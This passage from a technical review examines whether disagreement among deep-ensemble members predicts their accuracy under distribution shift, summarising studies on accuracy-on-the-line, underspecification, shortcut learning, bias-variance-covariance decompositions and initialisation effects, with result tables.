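Disagreement can also be a poor signal for detecting OOD inputs, which is a different task from classifying them correctly. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and tried to detect pictures that belonged to none of them. At a true positive rate of 95%, the false positive rate averaged across nine datasets was 78.8% using the members' disagreement (Jensen-Shannon divergence) and 62.1% using the entropy of a single network's prediction. Individual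 members often spread their predictions over many classes for the unfamiliar pictures, which limited how much those predictions could differ between members. Disagreement was the best signal only on ImageNet-O, a set of pictures chosen because a network assigns them wrong classes with high confidence.

### An ensemble compared with a larger network

An ensemble and a larger network could have the same overall accuracy but improve on different inputs. Abe and colleagues checked this with the first two models in the table above, an ensemble of four ResNet-18s and the wider WideResNet-18-4. Both had an average Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. For each image, they measured how much each model improved on a single ResNet-18's score.

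The improvements from averaging several small networks and from using one larger network had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Where averaging helped, the larger network usually helped too.

Part of this correlation is unavoidable because both improvements are measured from the same baseline. If the single ResNet-18 gets a picture badly wrong, almost any good model will improve on it. To account for this, Abe and colleagues also compared pairs of ensembles and pairs of larger networks with similar performance. The improvements of an ensemble and a larger network matched about as well as the improvements of two models of the same type, and a statistical test found no significant difference. This doesn't prove the improvements are identical, but it gives no sign that ensembles help with a special set of inputs, with or without shift.

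### Agreement on the line

Disagreement is also often predictable from ID data. Baek and colleagues measured agreement, which is one minus the disagreement rate, between pairs of neural networks on more than 20 shifts. They plotted each pair's OOD agreement against its ID agreement, again on a probit scale. Agreement followed a tight line when accuracy did (R² of at least 0.95), with nearly the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line, and the agreement fit was weak when the accuracy fit was weak (R² of 0.75 or less).

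| OOD dataset | Accuracy: slope, intercept, R² | Agreement: slope, intercept, R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216, 0.999 | 0.857, −0.205, 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287, 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226, 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, −0.309, 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274, 0.993 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.952, −0.163, 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121, 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.700, −0.037, 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094, 0.424 |
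| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.373, 0.046, 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075, 0.226 |

The match between the accuracy and agreement lines isn't perfect. On CIFAR-10.2, a second reproduction of the CIFAR-10 test set, their slopes differ by a statistically significant amount. The match also seems specific to neural networks. Random forests and other older methods followed the accuracy line for foggy CIFAR-10 pictures, but their agreement followed different lines. In fine-tuned networks, the match can depend on what makes the networks differ, as the section on pretrained models explains.

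This pattern makes it possible to estimate OOD accuracy without OOD labels. Baek and colleagues measured the agreement of many pairs of networks on ID data and on unlabelled OOD data, fitted a line, and applied its slope and intercept to each network's ID accuracy. Their average error was 1.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 2.1 on ImageNetV2, but 8.3 on Camelyon17, where the line fits poorly. A version that also uses each network's own OOD agreement reduced the Camelyon17 error to 5.5 points. The poor fit can be detected without labels, so it is a useful warning that the estimates may be inaccurate.

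### Predictable disagreement without extra accuracy

ID disagreement can predict OOD disagreement very well, but more diverse ensembles aren't more accurate on OOD data than expected from their ID accuracy. To show how both can be true, we can compare two invented ensembles that have the same ID accuracy, one with weaker members that disagree more. Their CIFAR-10.1 values come from the accuracy and agreement lines in the table above.

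| | Stronger, more similar members | Weaker, more varied members |
|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | |
| Average member accuracy | 94% | 92% |
| Disagreement rate | 4% | 8% |
| Ensemble accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| **CIFAR-10.1, expected** | | |
| Average member accuracy | 86.3% | 83.3% |
| Disagreement rate | 9.8% | 15.9% |
| Ensemble gain | +1.6 points | +4.6 points |
| Ensemble accuracy | 87.9% | 87.9% |

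Ensembles whose members disagree more on ID data also disagree more on OOD data, and they gain more from ensembling there. This larger gain doesn't lead to higher OOD accuracy, because it only makes up for the members being less accurate.

If two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one whose members disagree more could be more accurate on in-distribution (ID) data. The linear trend between ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy would then predict higher OOD accuracy too. But anyone who can measure the members' accuracy on labelled ID data can also measure the ensemble's accuracy, which already includes any gain from disagreement. When the linear trend holds, the ensemble's ID accuracy is therefore a better basis than disagreement for choosing between ensembles.

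Baek and colleagues fitted their lines for predicting OOD disagreement to pairs of very different networks. A line that fits such a wide range closely can still put two ensembles in the wrong order when their disagreement rates differ by a fraction of a percentage point, as those of similar deep ensembles may.

### Where the line breaks

Camelyon17 is an exception to accuracy on the line. Models have to detect tumours in tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

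The line can also fit poorly under a simple artificial corruption. On CIFAR-10 pictures with independent random noise in every pixel, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the pictures. Their mathematical model predicts this difference, because the line depends on the shift changing the data's spread by the same factor in every direction.

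ID and OOD accuracy can even move in opposite directions. For *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a shortcut for the label. They also gave many training images wrong labels. Among networks that fitted these noisy labels perfectly, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. With clean labels, the relation was positive despite the shortcut. It was also positive, but weaker, among networks that did not fit the noisy labels perfectly.

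Sanyal and colleagues' explanation is that a network memorises wrong labels by using features unrelated to the true class. Each such feature may have only a small influence, but a shift can change many of them at once, and the effects add up. In a simple linear version of the problem with some wrong labels, more training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy because there were more errors to memorise. They studied single networks, so it remains open whether ensembles of them would also lose OOD accuracy as ID accuracy rises.

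When the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy breaks down, ID accuracy is a poor basis for choosing an ensemble, but that doesn't make ID disagreement a good one. On Camelyon17, ID agreement accounts for only 23% of the variation in OOD agreement, so ID disagreement is an unreliable predictor of OOD disagreement, let alone OOD accuracy.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for predicting OOD accuracy on 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets, checking whether each method ranked the models correctly. The method based on agreement on the line had a rank correlation above 0.7 with true accuracy on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. The correlation was 0.996 on ImageNetV2 and 0.991 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

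It did much worse on datasets with strong shortcuts. The rank correlation was 0.16 on CelebA, where models have to recognise blond hair. Most blond people in the training pictures are women, and the OOD test consists of blond men. The correlation was 0.47 on Waterbirds, which tests waterbirds against land backgrounds, −0.53 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, and −0.64 on Camelyon17. Yu and colleagues suggest that models trained on CelebA classify blond men as not blond with high confidence because they have learnt to associate blond hair with women. Networks that share this shortcut can make the same wrong prediction.

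## Why networks that agree on ID data can fail together or split apart under shift

Networks that agree on ID data can make different predictions under shift if they rely on different features, or all be wrong at once if they rely on the same shortcut. A diversity score computed from their ID predictions is low in both cases, so it can't be used to predict which will happen.

### Underspecification

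Many different networks can fit the same training data about equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many networks with similar ID performance. Choices that make little difference to ID performance, such as the random seed, then determine which network it returns.

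One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with an infectious period of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.7 per day with an infectious period of 2 days. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 4.5%. More early data of the same kind would not show which is right.

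Neural networks have far more parameters than this model. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The networks' accuracy was almost the same on the standard test images but varied much more on heavily pixelated versions of them.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
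| ImageNet, brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ImageNet, contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

ID accuracy did not reliably indicate which of the 50 networks would do best on the corrupted images, as the confidence intervals for the correlations between ID accuracy and accuracy on those images all included zero. This is compatible with accuracy on the line, because a trend across thousands of models of very different quality gives little information about networks whose ID accuracies differ by a tenth of a point.

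ObjectNet consists of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The networks were about equally accurate on it, but pairs of them disagreed on 50.9% of its pictures, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet pictures from the same classes. Some of this increase is to be expected, since the networks were wrong on three out of four ObjectNet pictures. These figures describe individual networks, so they don't measure how much averaging would help.

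Linear models can have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated that one can substitute for another, and each model used a different set of substitutes. The models performed similarly on British patients but varied much more on non-British ones. The rank correlation between the models' performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

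In these cases, the training data leave open what a network should do outside their distribution. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this underspecification from a structural failure, where relying on the wrong feature improves accuracy on the training data. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks reflected doctors' judgements, which could draw on information missing from the picture, so the most accurate network on ID data would have to use the marks. Retraining with another seed would probably produce another network that relies on them. Structural failures therefore tend to make the members of an ensemble fail together, while underspecification allows their predictions to differ under shift.

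### Building networks that agree only on familiar data

It is possible to build such an ensemble on purpose. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, starts from one trained network and produces many variants that behave almost identically on ID data. For each variant, the method does the following:

1. Add a random change to the weights of a hidden layer.
2. Run a set of ID examples, called calibration data, through the changed layer.
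3. Refit the next layer by least squares so that its outputs on these examples stay as close as possible to those of the original network.

The refitted layer cancels most of the random change on the calibration data. On a new input x, it cancels only the part that the calibration examples predict:

remaining change at x = Θ × [change at x − Σ_i α_i(x) × change at calibration example i]

Here Θ contains the original weights of the next layer, the changes are in the hidden layer's output, and the least-squares fit determines the coefficients α_i(x). The two terms in brackets nearly cancel if x resembles the calibration data, but a large difference may remain if it doesn't. The variants can then disagree because each received a different random change.

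Quint mainly tested whether these ensembles are more uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC values below give the probability that a random OOD picture receives a higher uncertainty score than a random ID picture. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Ensemble | ID accuracy | AUROC, similar OOD datasets | AUROC, dissimilar OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 corrected variants | 95.6% | 91.6% | 95.1% |
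| CIFAR-10, deep ensemble of five | 96.6% | 91.1% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet, 20 corrected variants | 80.8% | 76.5% | 87.9% |
| ImageNet, same changes without correction | | 72.5% | 84.4% |

The original ImageNet network had an accuracy of 81.1%, so combining the 20 variants lowered it by only about a quarter of a point. On CIFAR-10, the variants detected OOD pictures slightly better than a deep ensemble, although they all came from a single training run. On ImageNet, a simpler method that measures how far a picture lies from the training data inside the network did better than the variants, with 78.8% and 92.6%.

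The uncertainty score is the entropy of the averaged prediction, so it doesn't isolate disagreement. Quint's experiments with simulated robots give more direct evidence. The networks predicted the robot's next movement, and the variants disagreed more on inputs further from the calibration data, with rank correlations of 0.90 for one robot and 0.75 for another.

But shift did not always increase uncertainty. For a simulated humanoid, the AUROC was 34% in one set of runs, so the ensemble was usually less uncertain about the shifted data. The AUROC was 84% in another set with a different protocol. Quint points out that an OOD input doesn't have to cause disagreement if the calibration data still predict how the random changes affect it.

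The image experiments used OOD images from other datasets to test detection, so they don't show whether disagreement makes the ensemble more accurate. They do show that members that agree closely on ID data can still differ a lot on other data.

### Three ensembles with identical ID predictions

Suppose an ensemble has to distinguish cows from camels, and in the ID data every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network can then classify every ID picture correctly using either the animal's shape or the background. If the shift puts every cow on sand and every camel on grass, networks that use shape are still always right, and networks that use the background are always wrong.

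Three ensembles of three members give these results:

| | No member uses shape | One member uses shape | Two members use shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ID data** | | | |
| Average member accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Disagreement rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Backgrounds reversed** | | | |
| Average member accuracy | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Disagreement rate | 0% | 67% | 67% |
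| Majority-vote accuracy | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gain over average member | 0 points | −33 points | +33 points |

The ensembles are indistinguishable on ID data. If every member also gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9, then variance, KL divergence and every other diversity measure based on the members' probabilities are also zero.

On the reversed pictures, unlabelled data would be enough to distinguish the first ensemble from the other two, but not those two from each other. In both, 67% of pairs of predictions disagree, yet the disagreement lowers accuracy in one and raises it in the other. If each member gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9, averaging improves the Brier score by 0.28 in both, but the ensemble's score is 0.80 with one shape member and 0.27 with two.

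A different shift could favour the background. Suppose fog hides the animals but not the ground, cows are back on grass, and networks that use shape have to guess independently. The first two ensembles would still be right every time, because at least two of their members use the background. The third would be right 75% of the time, because its two shape members would both guess wrong on the other 25% of pictures. Choosing an ensemble would therefore require some idea of the coming shift, even if we knew which features each member uses.

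### Bias, variance and covariance

A large ensemble ends up close to the average prediction of its training procedure, whether or not that average is right. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use a standard decomposition of squared error to describe what this means under shift. For an ensemble that averages the predictions of M members, it is

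expected OOD error = average over OOD inputs of [bias² + (1/M) × variance + ((M − 1)/M) × covariance]

As in the decomposition by Wood and colleagues, variance is how much one network's prediction changes between training runs, and averaging the members' predictions reduces variance but not bias. Bias here is the difference between the correct answer and the average prediction over all possible runs. The new term, covariance, is how strongly two members deviate from that average prediction in the same direction. It is zero if their deviations are unrelated and equals the variance if the members always make the same prediction.

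A single network's expected error is bias² + variance. Subtracting the ensemble's error gives the expected gain:

expected gain = ((M − 1)/M) × (variance − covariance)

Bias doesn't appear in the gain, so a large gain can accompany a large error.

For example, in the cow-and-camel task, let s be the share of training runs that produce a network that uses shape, and suppose the runs are independent, so the covariance is zero. For each picture with a reversed background, a network outputs 1 if it recognises the animal and 0 otherwise. The average output is s, the squared bias is (1 − s)², and the variance is s(1 − s).

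| Share of runs that use shape | Squared bias | Variance | Expected error, one network | Expected error, 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The last two rows have the same variance, the same expected disagreement and the same gain of 0.23 from averaging 20 networks. They differ in bias, so a majority vote of very many networks would almost always be wrong if 40% of runs use shape and almost always right if 60% do. On ID data, bias and variance are zero in all three rows.

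Covariance matters when members share something random, such as a training set. If one training set leads every network to rely on the background, but another set from the same source would not, the networks' shared error counts as covariance. If nearly every training set from that source would have the same effect, the error counts as bias. Adding members trained on the same set removes neither.

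### Which errors grow under which shift

Ramé and colleagues argue that correlation shifts mainly increase bias and input shifts mainly increase variance. If so, averaging should help with input shifts but do little against correlation shifts.

The paper's analysis of bias assumes that the average prediction over training runs is nearly correct on every ID input. The squared bias on OOD data then comes from two sources. One is inputs that occur in both datasets but have different correct answers in each, which the paper identifies with correlation shift. The other, which the paper calls support mismatch, is inputs that never occur in the ID data, where the average prediction can be wrong by any amount.

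Either kind of shift can produce the second source of error, support mismatch. A cow on sand has the same correct label before and after the shift, but the combination never occurred in the ID data. Misclassifying it therefore counts as support mismatch in the formula, even though the broken link between background and label caused the mistake. An input shift can also create support mismatch by introducing new kinds of pictures. Averaging does not remove this part of the error either.

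For variance, the argument uses a theoretical setting called the kernel regime, in which a very wide network behaves like a Gaussian process. Further assumptions are that all training inputs have the same size, as measured by the kernel, and that they barely influence one another. Under these conditions, the average variance on OOD inputs is

variance = c × (distance between ID and OOD inputs)² + terms that depend only on the OOD inputs

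where c is positive and grows with the number of training examples. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of inputs by their average similarities. For a fixed OOD dataset, variance grows as the training inputs become less similar to it. Labels don't appear in the formula, so changing only the relation between inputs and labels has no effect on variance.

The derivation also assumes fixed starting weights, whereas the members of a deep ensemble start from different weights. The general decomposition into bias, variance and covariance assumes only squared loss, noise-free labels and members produced by the same kind of training procedure. But the claim about which shift increases which term depends on the derivation's additional assumptions, so it needs experimental support.

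### Where OOD diversity tracked the gain

OfficeHome contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles. Ramé and colleagues trained networks on clip art, product pictures and photographs, then tested them on artworks. This change in style is mostly an input shift.

They combined two to nine networks at a time and measured diversity with the ratio-error. Groups that were more diverse on the artworks had a larger gain over their average member. This relation was steeper for larger groups, as the factor (M − 1)/M in the decomposition predicts. It also held when diversity was measured from the networks' internal representations, and for artworks in a second collection, PACS.

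This is good evidence that OOD diversity can accompany a gain under input shift, but it doesn't test whether diversity measured on ID data predicts that gain. Ramé and colleagues measured diversity on the artworks themselves, using the ratio-error, which requires the artworks' labels. They also plotted the gain from weight averaging, which merges several networks into one by averaging their weights. This works only if the networks' weights are close enough, so the full decomposition for weight averaging has a fourth term, called locality, that grows with the distance between the weights. In this experiment, the merged network was slightly but consistently more accurate than an ensemble that averaged predictions.

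An appendix to *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* tests two changes that made the networks more diverse on the artworks. The ordinary ensemble of 20 networks was 66.1% accurate when all the networks started with the same final layer and used similar training settings. Giving each network a different final layer at the start raised accuracy to 67.5%. Using a much wider range of training settings lowered it to 64.3%, because some settings produced poor networks.

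Ramé and colleagues also tested ensembles of 20 networks on five datasets in which input shift dominates, including OfficeHome and PACS. For each dataset, they trained on all but one style, source or location, tested on the one left out, and averaged the results over the possible choices. The single network in the table had the highest ID validation accuracy of 20. The last row shows their test of a correlation shift.

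| Dataset | Single network | Ensemble of 20 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5% | 88.0% | +2.5 points |
| VLCS | 77.6% | 78.7% | +1.1 points |
| OfficeHome | 67.4% | 70.5% | +3.1 points |
| TerraIncognita | 48.3% | 51.0% | +2.7 points |
| DomainNet | 44.1% | 47.4% | +3.3 points |
| ColoredMNIST, colours reversed | 10.3% | 9.9% | −0.4 points |

ColoredMNIST consists of coloured handwritten digits in two classes. In the training data, colour usually indicates the right class. In the reversed test data, it indicates the wrong class 90% of the time, so a network that uses only colour would classify 10% of the digits correctly. The single network and the ensemble both had almost exactly this accuracy.

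If two networks each classify about 10% of the digits correctly, both are wrong on at least 80% of them, so disagreement could not have helped much here.

Using labelled test data to choose networks raised the single network's accuracy to 21.5%, but the ensemble's stayed at 9.9%. IRM and Fishr, two methods designed to ignore features whose relation to the label varies between training sets, reached about 59% when networks were chosen this way, but only about 10% otherwise. The ensemble's failure is therefore not unusual for this test, but *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* reports no evidence that averaging 20 networks makes the shortcut less harmful.

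### Why independent runs learn the same shortcut

One feature is often much easier to learn than the others, so the networks in an ensemble can all come to rely on the same one. If training picked at random between shape and background, an ensemble would usually contain some networks of each kind. But once a network can distinguish cows from camels by the colour of the ground, its training loss is already low, and the remaining errors do little to make it learn the animals' outlines. This tendency to learn the simplest feature that works is called simplicity bias.

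The colour of the ground is easier to learn than the outline of a cow, whatever the random seed, so independent runs can all learn the same shortcut even if the data contain another feature that would work just as well. In the example above, simplicity bias pushes the share of runs that use shape towards zero. Variance and disagreement then disappear, and all the remaining error is bias. Some training methods try to prevent this by forcing members to use different features, as a later section explains.

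In *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Hidayat (2026) ran a small experiment that varied how easy the shortcut was to learn. Hidayat placed black silhouettes of handwritten digits on photographs from CIFAR-10, using a different set of photographs for each digit class. A network could therefore learn either to read the digit or to memorise which photographs went with which class. Memorising is easy with one photograph per class and much harder with 64.

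Hidayat then tested the networks in two ways. The first test reassigned the familiar photographs to different digits, so that the background pointed to a wrong class. The second used photographs the networks had never seen, so that the background pointed to no class in particular. These are the main results for a very small network with about 62,000 weights:

| Photographs per class | Test backgrounds | One network | Ensemble of eight | Gain |
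|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | familiar, reassigned | 37.5% | 42.1% | +4.6 points |
| 8 | familiar, reassigned | 71.3% | 88.4% | +17.1 points |
| 4 | new | 45.7% | 67.6% | +21.9 points |

With eight background photographs per class, the ensemble also predicted the class indicated by the background less often than a single network did (16.3% of pictures versus 26.9%). With only one or two photographs per class, the networks followed the background almost every time, and averaging did not help. With 32 or more, single networks were already right on over 91% of pictures, which left little room for improvement. Ensembles helped most in between, where some networks followed the background on some pictures, but on most pictures not all of them did.

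ID accuracy stayed high throughout, so the members had little room to disagree on ID data. The thesis doesn't report how much they disagreed, but an ID score probably couldn't have predicted gains as different as 4.6 and 17.1 points.

The gain also depended on the type of shift. With four photographs per class, it was nearly five times as large on new backgrounds as on reassigned ones. This is probably because networks that follow a reassigned background all predict the same wrong class. Suppose three of eight networks recognise a digit and the other five follow the background. If the background is reassigned, the five agree on a wrong answer and outvote the three. On a new background, the five may spread their wrong answers over several classes, so the three can win. Hidayat averaged probabilities instead of counting votes, but the same reasoning applies if the networks are similarly confident.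 The new photographs also changed the inputs in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate this effect.

The gains are uncertain and depend on the training method. The 95% confidence interval for the 17.1-point gain is 8.4 to 26.8 points. Hidayat used squared loss for that result, while most classifiers use cross-entropy. With cross-entropy and eight photographs per class, accuracy was about 38% for one network and 37% for the ensemble. The largest gain with cross-entropy was 5.3 points, at 16 photographs per class. Hidayat also didn't test real photographs with natural shortcuts, which are usually less reliable in training than these artificial ones.

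Larger networks were more vulnerable to the shortcut. With eight photographs per class, a network of a different design with 175,000 weights got 13.0% of the reassigned pictures right, compared with 71.3% for the small one. Hidayat suggests that larger networks can memorise more photographs and so have less need to learn the digits. But size was not always a disadvantage. With 16 photographs per class, a single network with 369,000 weights was 25.4 points more accurate than an ensemble of two networks with 349,000 weights between them. That comparison excludes results with less than 90% ID accuracy, which made up 6 of the smaller design's 20 results across single networks and ensembles of two.

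## How random initialisation affects disagreement under shift

Networks that start from different random weights usually make different predictions after training, and the differences tend to grow under shift. But the amount of disagreement also depends on training settings that have little to do with accuracy. The effect of random initialisation is easiest to see in networks trained from scratch, because fine-tuning from shared pretrained weights limits it.

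### Separate runs and copies from one run

Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one, so researchers have looked for less demanding ways to obtain ensemble members. They can save copies of a single network at different points in its training, or sample new weights close to those of a trained network. Fort and colleagues compared the predictions of such networks with those of networks trained from separate initialisations. Copies from one run made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart. Networks sampled from the surrounding weights also made similar predictions. Separate initialisations gave much more varied predictions at a given accuracy than any of the sampling methods.

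*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* reports results on in-distribution data and on images with the most severe CIFAR-10-C corruptions. The deep ensembles each had four ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. The comparison also included Monte Carlo dropout, which gets its four predictions from one trained network.

| | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
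| Jensen-Shannon divergence | – | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| **CIFAR-10-C** | | | |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | – | 0.088 | 0.176 |
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| Log loss | 2.55 | 2.05 | 1.68 |

The deep ensemble's divergence was almost five times as high on the corrupted pictures, but its accuracy advantage over a single network rose only from 1.1 to 1.7 points. Its members also disagreed twice as much as the dropout predictions did, and this extra disagreement came with a clearly lower log loss but no gain in accuracy. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with none of the CIFAR-10 classes, the deep ensemble's divergence was higher still, at 0.277.

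### A linear model with more weights than examples

In a linear model, we can calculate exactly how much disagreement comes from the initial weights. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, considers a model whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, f(x) = x·w. The model has more weights than training examples, and a true set of weights w* gives every label exactly. Each initial weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation α, the initialisation scale.

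Training then works as follows:

1. The gradient of the squared error is Σ_i (x_i·w − y_i) x_i, a weighted sum of the training inputs x_i.
2. Gradient descent can therefore change w only in directions that are combinations of training inputs. The part of w at right angles to all of them keeps its initial value.
3. In the directions that can change, only one solution fits every example, so all members reach the same one.

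Write w₀ for a member's initial weights and Px for the part of an input x at right angles to every training input. The trained member's prediction is

f(x) = (a fitted part that is the same for every member) + (Px)·w₀

Only the second term differs between members, so

variance between members at x = α² × ‖Px‖²

If x is a combination of training inputs, Px is zero and all the members agree exactly.

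Suppose the top-left pixel is black, with value 0, in every training picture. The gradient for its weight is always zero, so each ensemble member keeps its own random initial weight. ID pictures also have a black corner, so this weight never affects the members' predictions on them. If the OOD pictures have a white corner, each member adds a different random number to its output.

ID disagreement isn't always zero, because a new ID input may not be a linear combination of the training inputs. Young tested the formula with 60 weights and 20 training examples. If inputs point in random directions, then even without a shift, an average of two-thirds of a new input's squared length lies outside the span of the training inputs. The variance in ensembles of 256 members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%, across initialisation scales that differed by a factor of about 300.

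### More disagreement, same error

Combining Young's formula with the decomposition into bias and variance gives the ensemble's error. The members' average prediction misses the true answer by (Px)·w*, because the data contain no information about that part of the true weights. For an ensemble of M members,

expected squared error = [(Px)·w*]² + α²‖Px‖² / M

and the expected gain over the average member is (1 − 1/M) × α²‖Px‖². A larger α increases disagreement and gain together, but it doesn't change the first term, which is all that remains in a very large ensemble.

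Suppose each ensemble member is a linear model with two weights, whose true values are 2 and 1, and the only training example is (1, 0), with label 2. Training sets every member's first weight to 2 and leaves the second at its random initial value. If every ID input has 0 as its second value, the members are always right on ID data and never disagree. On the OOD input (1, 1), the right answer is 3, but the members' predictions vary with their second weights, and average 2 if those weights average 0.

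| Initialisation scale α | ID disagreement | OOD error, one member | OOD error, ensemble of five | OOD gain | OOD error, very large ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.002 | 0.008 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 1 |

These ensembles can be told apart by their disagreement on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, but not by their disagreement on in-distribution data. Averaging the members' predictions gives a squared error lower than the members' average by exactly the variance between them, so OOD disagreement measures the OOD gain. However, choosing the five-member ensemble with the most OOD disagreement would select the one with the largest error.

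Young's main concern is whether disagreement measures how much the data leave unknown. If the true weights came from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct uncertainty about the answer would be τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times this. Since the factor is the same for every input, disagreement within one ensemble still indicates which inputs the data constrain least. But one ensemble may show more disagreement than another only because its initialisation scale α is larger.

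Young also describes a different kind of training, in which disagreement disappears even though the answer remains unknown. Networks learn from many simulated tasks, each with a hidden coin toss that decides whether a certain label has a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. The result can't be inferred from a task's data, so the best prediction is 0.5. In ensembles of eight small networks, every member learnt to predict about 0.5, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their predictions fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035. The correct value, based on how much the coin toss would reveal about the label, was 0.368 throughout. Young considers the linear case closer to an ordinary deep ensemble, whose members all train on one fixed dataset.

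The linear formula omits several features of real training. Weight decay, for example, shrinks all the weights and would gradually remove the random part that the data don't constrain. Neural networks are also nonlinear in their inputs, so their initial weights can affect predictions in other ways.

### Two sources of variation in wide networks

A very wide network can behave almost linearly in its weights during training, even though its output is not linear in the input. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use this to separate two effects of random initialisation. After training with squared error, the network's prediction is approximately

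f(x) = f₀(x) + Q(x) × [training labels − initial predictions on the training inputs]

Here f₀ is the network's output before training. The bracket contains the corrections that training must make on the training examples, and Q(x) determines how those corrections change the output at a new input x. Q depends on the network's initial gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in each weight.

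In Young's linear model, the gradient is the input, so Q is the same for every member and only f₀ varies. In a neural network, Q varies too, but the variance it adds shrinks in proportion to 1/width and vanishes at infinite width.

Kobayashi and colleagues first illustrated the two effects with points arranged in a star on a plane. Variation in f₀ made the members disagree more on inputs farther from the training points, while variation in the gradients made disagreement depend on the input's direction. Two ensembles could therefore have the same average disagreement but disagree on different inputs.

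They then removed one source of variation at a time from trained networks. They removed the variation in f₀ by subtracting each network's initial output from its final output. To remove the variation in the gradients instead, they started all members from the same weights and replaced each member's initial output with that of a different untrained random network.

The AUROC values in the table use the variance between members as the uncertainty score. The OOD images are FashionMNIST clothing for the MNIST networks and SVHN house numbers for the CIFAR-10 networks.

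| | Both sources vary | Only the gradients vary | Only the initial outputs vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully connected network, MNIST** | | | |
| ID accuracy | 95.7% | 94.4% | 97.5% |
| AUROC | 97.4% | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| **Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10** | | | |
| ID accuracy | 62.7% | 57.0% | 58.8% |
| AUROC | 55.7% | 55.4% | 45.5% |
| **WideResNet, CIFAR-10, cross-entropy** | | | |
| ID accuracy | 89.4% | 89.6% | 89.0% |
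| AUROC | 90.0% | 89.9% | 89.4% |

No source of variation was best for every network. The AUROC of 45.5% means the members tended to disagree slightly less on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 pictures, so unfamiliar inputs don't always increase disagreement.

The effects were small for the WideResNet, the most realistic of these networks. Kobayashi and colleagues report a significant advantage on most OOD datasets from removing the variation in f₀, but they counted any improvement with p < 0.2 as significant. With cross-entropy, the largest improvement was 0.4 points. The modifications also changed ID accuracy, so disagreement was not the only difference between the ensembles. Like Quint's image experiments, these tests measured detection, not accuracy under shift.

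### Changing a single weight

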